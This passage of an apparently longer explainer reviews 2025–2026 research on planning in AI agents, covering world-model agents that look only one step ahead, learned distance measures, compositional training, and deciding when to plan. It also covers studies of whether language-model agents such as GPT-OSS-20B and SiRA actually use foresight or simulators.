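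## Agents that have a world model but look only one step ahead

Some agents plan badly even with a world model, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan without being given one. A model predicts what each action would do, but the agent must also use those predictions and have a way to judge them. Some language-model agents with access to a simulator fail to use it. An agent that does use its model at every move, but predicts only the next state and picks the action whose result looks closest to its goal, can still make the same mistake as the local agent that walked to the nearest lamp.

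### The cliff experiment

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) tested agents of this kind on a 6 × 6 grid with seven cliff squares. An agent that enters a cliff square can never move again. Each agent sees an image of the grid. Its model has an *encoder*, which turns the image into a list of 32 numbers called an *embedding*, and a *predictor*, which estimates the embedding that each action would lead to. Both learned from 50,000 random moves, without rewards or any label for the cliff.

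At each step, the agent takes the action whose predicted embedding is nearest to the goal's embedding. Hu used only starts and goals for which the direct route crosses the cliff.

One agent's model used the training method from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which trains the encoder and predictor together to make accurate predictions. An encoder could make prediction easy by giving every image the same embedding, so the method also forces the embeddings to spread out. This agent reached none of the goals and fell in 64% of runs. Agents trained with two other standard ways of keeping embeddings apart did little better. One reached no goals and fell in 32% of runs, and the other reached 2% of goals and fell in 48% of runs.

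An agent trained with Hu's own method, Sense, reached 87% of the goals and never fell. It had the same network design and training data as the other agents and also looked one step ahead, but it did better because the distances between its embeddings meant something different. LeWorldModel's encoder placed the square beyond the edge close to the square before it, so the shortest way to the goal in the embedding led over the cliff.

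A second test rules out poor prediction as the main cause. Hu had the agents search three steps ahead and moved the goal up to 40 steps away. The LeWorldModel agent had succeeded every time when the goal was only three steps away, but for the farthest goals it failed in 42% of trials, even when Hu replaced its learned predictor with the grid's exact physics. Its failure rate with the learned predictor was about the same.

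### How a distance can carry information about the whole route

Suppose the goal is two squares east of the agent and the square between them is a cliff. The cliff extends one square further north, and a wall runs along the south side, so the shortest safe route goes round the north end and takes 6 steps.

| Action | Straight-line distance afterwards | Safe steps still needed |
|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | No route, since the agent has fallen |
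| Stay | 2 | 6 |
| North | 2.2 | 5 |
| West | 3 | 7 |

An agent that minimises straight-line distance walks off the edge, while one that minimises the number of safe steps to the goal goes north and chooses correctly at every step. Both agents have an accurate model and look one step ahead, but computing the step counts in the last column required considering the whole route.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the standard result that a one-step search using optimal state values finds the best long-term action, because the optimal value of a state already includes the rewards of all future behaviour.

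Wang and colleagues showed in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) that the value functions of goal-reaching tasks are equivalent to *quasimetrics*, which are distances that may differ with the direction of travel. The number of safe steps in the table is such a distance, and its negative is the value of a state when every step gives a reward of −1.

Sense learns a directed distance of this kind. The distance from embedding x to embedding y is

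d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ),

so only the numbers that increase on the way from x to y count. If a safe square has the embedding (5, 2) and a fallen agent has (0, 2), the distance from safe to fallen is 0 and the distance back is 5.

In training, the encoder receives an image and a batch of candidates, one of which came later in the same run, and learns to make the distance to that candidate smaller than the distances to the others. The data contain falls but no recoveries, so training shortens the distance into the cliff and lengthens the distance out of it. When the agent plans, it adds the distance from the predicted state to the goal and the distance from the goal back to that state, which makes a fall look very far from any goal.

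Hu also trained a version with a symmetric distance. When it searched for the farthest goals, 7% of its trials on the grid ended with a fall, and 33% of its trials in another environment ended with a tipped cup. Sense had no such accidents in either environment. In a pendulum task, however, the pole fell in about a fifth of trials with both versions.

The Sense agent predicts only one step ahead and relies on stored information for everything after that, although it behaves as though it were planning globally. Its distances come from random movement, so they reflect how often that movement leads from one place to another and only roughly indicate the shortest safe route. If a new hole opened in the floor and the agent corrected only its predictor, it would predict the fall and not step in, but its distances could still keep leading it to the edge of the hole instead of around it.

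### Looking further, aiming nearer or measuring better

Searching several steps ahead can have the same problem as looking only one step ahead. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aim Short to Reach Far* that an agent can stand still forever even if it predicts perfectly and searches its next five actions perfectly. In their example, the agent moves along the curve (s, s²) towards a goal at (2, 4), and each action can increase s by at most 1/8. The squared distance to the goal is 15.3 at s = −1.5 and rises to 18 at s = −1 and 20 at s = 0 before falling to zero at the goal. From s = −1.5, five actions can take the agent no further than s = −0.875. Every move within that range leaves it farther from the goal, so staying put scores best.

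In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) found a similar limit in simulated robot-arm tasks. A planner that used the simulator itself as its model and searched five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model, the planner succeeded almost as often at twenty steps (40%). The learned predictor got better at ranking actions for more distant targets when it could look as far ahead as the target, but not when it was made 81 times larger.

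On whole tasks, planning with the learned model succeeded in 30% of episodes with a five-step search and regular replanning, and in 47% when the search extended to the goal. Giving the planner sub-goals spaced five steps apart along an expert's demonstration raised success to 76%. The demonstration already provided a route, so the planner only had to search as far as the next sub-goal.

Liu and colleagues get sub-goals without an expert. Their method searches old recordings for a segment that begins like the present situation and ends like the goal, then uses the image five steps into that segment as the sub-goal. With the same frozen LeWorldModel models, this raised the average success rate on four tasks from 9.2% to 59.8%.

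A better distance measure can also work without sub-goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) used a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a world of two rooms separated by a wall with a door. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two images, and the planner used this estimate in place of the distance between embeddings. The planner then reached 98% of goals a hundred steps away, up from 26%, with no change to the world model. For points equally far apart in a straight line, the estimate was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, while the distance between embeddings was 4% lower.

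The replacement worked less well on the model that Maes and colleagues had released. The learned estimate raised success only from 14% to 34%, while a simpler distance between estimated positions, which ignores the wall, reached 70%. Singh attributes this to the released model's less accurate predictions, which meant the network received embeddings unlike those of real images during planning. Training the network on predicted embeddings as well did not fully solve the problem. Singh tested only one environment, but *Time-to-Goal* (Yu, 2026) reports that a learned measure of time to the goal raised LeWorldModel's average success on four benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%.

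### Transitions that a model could have worked out

A search can cover the whole route and still fail if the model is wrong about some of the steps. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) asked whether models correctly predict transitions that they have never seen but could infer. For example, if "left" leads from square 5 to square 4, and "right" always undoes "left", then "right" must lead from 4 to 5.

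They built worlds of 1,024 states whose actions obeyed a rule of this kind, and held out 10% of one action's transitions from the training data. The rule and the remaining transitions were always enough to determine the missing ones. They then trained models in two ways on the same paths, such as "5, left, 4, left, 3":

- In *next-state training*, the model receives each intermediate state. It predicts 3 from "5, left, 4, left".
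- In *compositional training*, the intermediate states are targets but not inputs. The model predicts 3 from "5, left, left".

Both kinds of model learned the transitions in the data. On transitions missing from the data, compositional models averaged 96% accuracy and next-state models less than 1%. These figures cover three rules: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, and one action equals two others in succession. Neither kind of model learned the rule that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the starting state, at least in these worlds.

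A simplified linear model suggests why. Each state s has a vector x_s, each action a has a matrix M_a, and the model predicts the next state from the product M_a x_s. Next-state training requires only that the prediction be correct, so the product for moving left from state 5, M_L x₅, can be very different from x₄. In compositional training, that product is the input for the second action, which encourages M_L x₅ = x₄. If this holds for all the transitions in the data, each observed path that goes left and then right gives M_R M_L x = x. With enough such paths, M_R M_L must be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The model can then predict the missing move, right from state 4, because M_R x₄ = M_R M_L x₅ = x₅.

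Detkov and Thomson next used the models to control agents in two of these worlds, a simulated room and a scanned real home. They chose goals at most four actions away for which every shortest path crossed a missing transition, and tried three uses of each model:

- *Search* finds the shortest path to the goal through the model's predicted transitions.
- *Imagination* trains a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. The policy then acts without predicting anything.
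- *Representation* trains a policy to imitate good routes, using the model's embeddings of the current state and the goal. The training routes contain no missing transitions.

Agents with next-state models took a shortest path to at most 29% of the goals in every world and with every use of the model that Detkov and Thomson tested. Agents with compositional models did so for 48% to 99% of the goals.

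The difference is much less visible if one counts only whether the agent reached the goal. A controller that used only the observed transitions reached 79% of the goals in the room, 96% in the home and 85% in the world where the order of actions didn't matter. Every shortest path included a transition it didn't have, so it always took a longer route. It would have failed every time if it had been limited to the number of steps in the shortest path. Reaching a goal is therefore weak evidence of a complete model when the agent has time to take a detour.

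Search made performance worse in the scanned home, where it failed on 40% of the goals with a next-state model, compared with 4% for the controller that kept to observed transitions. The search chose routes through transitions that did not exist. In the artificial worlds, 64% of the next-state models' errors on missing transitions were predictions of the result of a different action from the same state.

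The representation policies did well without any search. They averaged 0.75 with compositional models and 0.23 with next-state models on a score that divides the shortest path length by the agent's path length and counts failures as zero. As with Sense, the arrangement of the embeddings contained information the agent could use without simulating.

Compositional models are still less accurate on longer chains of inference. When a missing transition followed directly from observed ones, models trained on two-action paths got it right 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49% when they had to infer another missing transition first, and to 15% with one more stage of inference. Training on longer paths helped. Detkov and Thomson also added compositional training to LeWorldModel, which raised its success rate in the two-room world from 87% to 94%.

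### Learning when to plan

Planning takes time, so an agent with a good model may do better to plan only when necessary. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to choose between a reactive policy, which picks one action immediately, and a slower planner, which searches an accurate model to a short, medium or long depth. The agent carries out each plan in full without checking it along the way. Each action takes one unit of time and planning takes half a unit per step, so making and carrying out a 10-step plan takes 15 units.

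The reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks. The controller receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a measure of the networks' uncertainty, which is high when they disagree. It also receives the recent history of all three. It does not observe the environment, because unfamiliar scenes could then mislead it as they do the reactive policy. Labiosa and Hanna trained the controller by model-free reinforcement learning to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

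The table shows the average time taken, including planning, in five environments. Box Push is a small version of Sokoban. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, and in Fetch, a robot arm reaches around obstacles.

| Environment | Learned controller | Best fixed choice | Always reactive | Controller's reactive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
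| DoorKey | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

In Box Push, the controller either reacted or made a long plan. One long plan can cover 15 moves, so the planner chose far more of the moves than the percentages suggest. Always making short plans gave a cost of 306.1, more than twice that of never planning. Even with a perfect model, a short search could not find the long series of pushes that the puzzle requires, and each attempt added to the cost.

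The controller planned less often when the penalty for planning was higher, but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan for. Adding a small amount of noise to the actions also reduced planning. The share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%, because errors build up while the agent carries out a plan without new observations.

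In a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. The controller called the planner in unfamiliar situations, the resulting plans became training examples, and the networks' uncertainty fell. By the end, the controller had stopped calling the planner. Like the fixed rule "always go to the far lamp", the reactive policy now relied on planning done earlier.

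An accurate model made this arrangement safer than it would often be in practice, because the controller calls the planner mainly in unfamiliar situations, where a learned model is most likely to be wrong. Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier evidence that learned models work better in unfamiliar situations than reactive policies do, but they leave testing the controller with learned models to future work.

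They also leave open whether the controller would detect a good reactive policy becoming worse. Agreement among the networks suggests that a situation resembles their training, but they can still agree on a bad action. If somebody moved the one-way door in the lamp errand to a place the robot could not see from its starting position, all four networks would still choose the far lamp. The controller might detect the lack of progress towards the dock and call the planner, but by then the robot would already be behind the door.

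## Language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a large language model and a program that connects it to an environment, such as a web browser or a game. The program describes the current situation in text. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, the program carries out the action, and the loop starts again with the result. The model contains a lot of information about the consequences of actions because its training text describes many of them. Whether it uses this information to choose between actions is much less clear, and several experiments suggest that it often does not.

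### What a written plan shows

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) describes the common ReAct method, which prompts a model to reason explicitly before every action. The model may write a plan without comparing options, such as "touch the nearest lamp, then go to the dock". It might instead write down its chance of reaching the dock from each lamp and choose the lamp with the better chance.

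Such an agent is planning globally if its comparison determines its choice. But the model may have already chosen a lamp and written the comparison to justify it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's explanations need not reflect what drives its decisions. A model may also compare outcomes internally without writing a plan, as the Sokoban network did.

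An agent's response to failure is also ambiguous evidence of planning. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) classes an agent's behaviour as model-free if it repeats the same call after an error, and as model-based if it identifies the type of error and changes strategy. But an error message is a cue, and a rule such as "after a timeout, try another site" would produce the same change without any prediction. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is stricter and does not count it as search when an agent tries a new approach only after the old one has failed. This criterion fits global planning better, because an agent that discovers its mistake only after passing through a one-way door cannot go back and try another route.

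### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a text map of a whole grid, showing the walls, its position and the goal, and chose one move at a time. A run ended if the model took more than one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route required. Arghal and colleagues set reasoning effort to low because at higher settings the model did not finish reasoning about the harder grids, even with 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

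The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97% on 7 × 7 grids to 79% on 15 × 15 grids. It also fell as the walls became denser, from 100% on open grids to 84% at a density of 0.8 and 67% at a density of 1, where the grid is a maze without loops. On an open grid, the goal's position is enough to choose a correct move, because moving towards the goal is always correct, but the correct route through a maze often leads away from the goal. Each square of a maze without loops has only one correct move, and a typical corridor square has two open neighbours, so choosing between them at random would be right about half the time, which is not far below the model's 67%.

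Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model does not seem to rely on a preferred direction or a familiar layout.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key in three different settings:

- In the first, the key opened a door that blocked the route. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.
- In the second, there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal 99% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.
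- In the third, there were two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

The first result shows that the model can complete a sequential goal, but the task did not require global planning because the prompt explained that keys unlock doors and there was only one way through. In the other two settings, the key acted as a reactive cue. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with goals from its training text, since players often collect keys in games.

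### What the probes recovered

Like the Sokoban researchers, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activations. One set of probes predicted whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Linear probes averaged 39% accuracy, while small neural networks reached about 70%. The recovered map usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

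This map represents the current state, not the effects of actions. The prompt contained the full grid, so it is unsurprising that some of the grid could be recovered. The model's mistakes are more informative. Depending on the grid size, between 42% and 74% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the blurred map had been correct. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid.

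Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, using activations from just before or just after the model's written reasoning:

| Correctly predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| Next 4 moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Next 5 moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to predict and later moves harder to predict. It also reduced the map's accuracy from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the general layout towards the immediate choice. But the probes used only three tokens, and the model could still access everything it had written, so it may have kept its plan in the text.

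Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because routes tend to continue towards the goal, and a probe that decoded only the goal's direction would often predict several moves correctly. Unlike the Sokoban researchers, Arghal and colleagues did not alter the map or the plan to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

The evidence suggests that the model followed cues and also looked ahead to some extent. It was drawn to the useless key, but it also took detours, and its activations contained some information about later moves. The study does not show that the model compared complete routes, so the case for global planning is weak.

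In some informal tests on partly hidden grids, language models' behavior looked more like local planning. GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends, even at high reasoning effort. Its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, avoided the walls but still retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends.

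### Better moves that the model does not choose

An agent may head for a known dead end because it lacks the knowledge to choose better or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of unused knowledge in GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model. Each agent had 24 steps to cross a 5 × 5 grid. It could see only the neighbouring squares but kept a record of everything it had seen.

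For each possible move, Luo and colleagues calculated how long the shortest remaining route would be, treating unseen squares as open. They then trained linear probes to recover these lengths from the model's activations. The probes often identified the best move when the agent chose a worse one:

| Model | Grids solved | Agent chose wrongly, probe chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 58% of decisions |
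| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 38% of decisions |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% | 34% of decisions |

The opposite case, in which the agent was right and the probe wrong, made up less than 2% of decisions. The probes also worked where a known obstacle required a detour, so they did not depend only on straight-line distance to the goal.

A trained probe may combine pieces of information that the model never combines, so Luo and colleagues also tried to change the agents' choices. Adjusting the activations in the direction the probe used had little consistent effect. They had more success when they measured how the activations changed as a square switched between open and blocked, then added the change that favoured the probe's preferred move. On 100 test grids, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. All three models also earned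 more reward in a simulated online shop.

These agents contain useful knowledge of the consequences of their moves but do not reliably act on it. This knowledge is a value for each move, like the numbers in the stored-value robot, so the results do not show that the models simulate routes.

### Simulators as tools

An accurate simulator might help an agent that fails to use what it knows. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine models that process both text and images. At each turn, the agent could either act or ask the simulator what an action would do. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, navigating to a target, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

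| Model | Episodes with at least one simulation | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

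Access to the simulator slightly raised the average success of two models and lowered that of six. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average success in every task.

GPT-5's overall gain was small, but its success rate changed more on individual tasks. It rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, the two tasks where a bad move is most clearly irreversible. The reported percentages imply 64 episodes of each task, so these gains amount to about eight and five extra successes.

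Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and let them use a video generator, Wan2.1, as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of questions, and the two Llama models used it for more than a third. No model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the failures and found that agents often got stuck in loops, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated results. When answering questions about images, models tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it. If the idea was wrong, the simulator could produce a plausible picture that made the model more confident in its mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, which is what global planning requires.

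Episodes with more simulations had lower success rates. Qian and colleagues attribute this to confusion, though harder episodes could cause both the extra simulations and the failures.

The test's design may also have limited the benefit. In the paper's algorithm, each simulation uses one of the agent's turns and starts from the real current state. The agent therefore cannot simulate a sequence of actions, even though planning in Sokoban often requires looking many moves ahead.

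### SiRA, an agent that always simulates

SiRA does not leave the decision to simulate to the model. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), who first described the system in *SimuRA*, built it to browse the web in five stages:

1. An *encoder* summarises the current page in words.
2. A *policy* makes 20 suggestions, such as "look only at direct flights", and the system groups similar ones together.
3. A *world model* predicts a summary of the page that each action would lead to.
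4. A *critic* judges how far each prediction would advance the goal.
5. An *actor* turns the best suggestion into a click or some typing.

Each stage is a separate prompt to a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments. The search goes only one action ahead, although an action such as "explore the website" may take several clicks. Deng and colleagues compared this agent with a reactive version that has the same encoder and actor but carries out the first action the policy proposes.

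Deng and colleagues ran the experiments in November and December 2024. The original paper reports the results for flight searches and for questions that require several websites. *SiRA*, the project page by Deng, Hou and colleagues under the new name, adds the result for general web tasks.

| Task | Reactive version | SiRA |
|---|---|---|
| 90 flight searches | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| 100 questions requiring several websites | 20.2% | 29.8% |
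| 100 general web tasks | 19% | 23% |

The evidence is strongest for the flight searches, where SiRA answered 29 questions correctly and the reactive version answered 13. SiRA also got stuck repeating an action less often (19% of searches, compared with 44%). On questions requiring several websites, it found more of the correct facts, but the share of completely correct answers rose only from 3% to 4%. On general web tasks, the two versions' results differed by four tasks.

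Deng and colleagues also report that SiRA completed 32.2% of flight searches, compared with 0% for BrowsingAgent, a popular web agent. This comparison provides little evidence about simulation, because errors in carrying out actions ended 93% of BrowsingAgent's attempts.

In February 2025 tests, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini replaced the reactive version's planner and succeeded on only 1.1% and 3.3% of flight searches. More written reasoning therefore did not substitute for SiRA's procedure, at least with those models and prompts.

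Even the comparison with the reactive version does not isolate the effect of simulation, because SiRA chooses among many suggestions while the reactive version has to take the first. A fairer test would have the critic choose among the same suggestions without any predictions.

### What the simulations contribute

Chen and Chen ran a test of this kind in November 2026, using ALFWorld, a text-based household game. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model scored four possible actions, each with a short note attached. The table shows how often the model gave the best action the highest score.

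| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its simulation of a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True results helped the models and mismatched simulations harmed them, so the models were clearly using the notes. The models' own simulations made no difference because they contained little the models weren't already using. Llama-3.1-8B simulated 86% of impossible actions as if they had worked. The larger models made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but they mostly predicted failure for actions they already scored lowest.

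Simulation helped more over whole games. Qwen3.8-27B won 81.3% of 134 games when it scored actions without notes and 90.3% when it used its own simulations, close to the 88.8% it won when it used the true results. Yet when it followed a simulation that placed a needed object in a new location, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, without making predictions, raised its success to 87.3%.

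Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation mainly restates what the agent already knows, at the moment it has to choose. This is useful, but it is closer to memory than to foresight. For example, a note that a shelf is empty saves the model from searching a long history for that fact.

Whether simulation helped Gemma-4-31B depends on the baseline. The model won 76.9% of games using its own simulations, compared with 70.9% when it scored actions without notes. But it won 77.6% when it took its first choice without scoring any actions.

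Part of SiRA's gain may therefore come from reminders and from having more suggestions to choose from. Chen and Chen tested different models in a much simpler environment, so their results do not show how large that part is.

### Planning at every step or only when needed

Comparing outcomes before every action also takes a lot of computation, and frequent planning can make an agent less consistent. Paglieri and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a network of places where the agent could see only its surroundings. They had the agent write a plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals.

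The agent that planned at every step backtracked most often in the network. Each new plan can reverse the one before it. For instance, a robot halfway between the two lamps could keep switching direction and reach neither.

Telling the model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then by reinforcement learning in Crafter. The resulting agent learned faster and reached difficult objectives more consistently than one trained on the same games with the plans removed. Without the imitation stage, an agent that could plan did worse than one that could not.

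The trained agent could also follow plans written by people, and these helped it collect a diamond, which it never did without them. Like Labiosa and Hanna's controller, it had learned when to plan. But its own plans were instructions to itself, and it did not have to predict the results of alternatives to write them. These plans may have helped mainly by keeping it working toward the same goal.

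*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that, on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned a whole series of tool calls in advance and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that planned step by step. They also used fewer tokens.

The SiRA team has also moved towards selective planning. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-30B to decide at each turn whether to write a plan. Each plan lists proposed actions and the situations they should lead to. Reinforcement learning made the plans 22.8% longer on average, but the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2 percentage points.

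Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 66.6% of a set of test questions correctly. Deng and colleagues retrained it with parts of its training data altered:

| Training data | Correct answers | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans without the action-and-prediction structure | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| No option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |

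Explicit predictions therefore added little to accuracy, at most 1.4 percentage points on 330 questions, while free-form reasoning had a far larger effect. Free-form reasoning may include comparisons between alternatives, but its effect on accuracy does not show how often such comparisons occur.

### The newest models

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since outperformed, so their success rates are a poor guide to what the best agents could do by late 2026. *Embo-Harness* (November 2026) tested newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, as controllers for robots that handle objects. Results generally improved with stronger models and more reasoning effort, but medium effort beat high effort.

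Removing earlier observations from the models' input saved time and left performance about the same, so current cues were apparently enough for most of what these tasks required. A better test of whether the newest models plan ahead would be a task like Herbert's errand with the two-slot bin, where the right choice depends on something the robot can no longer see.
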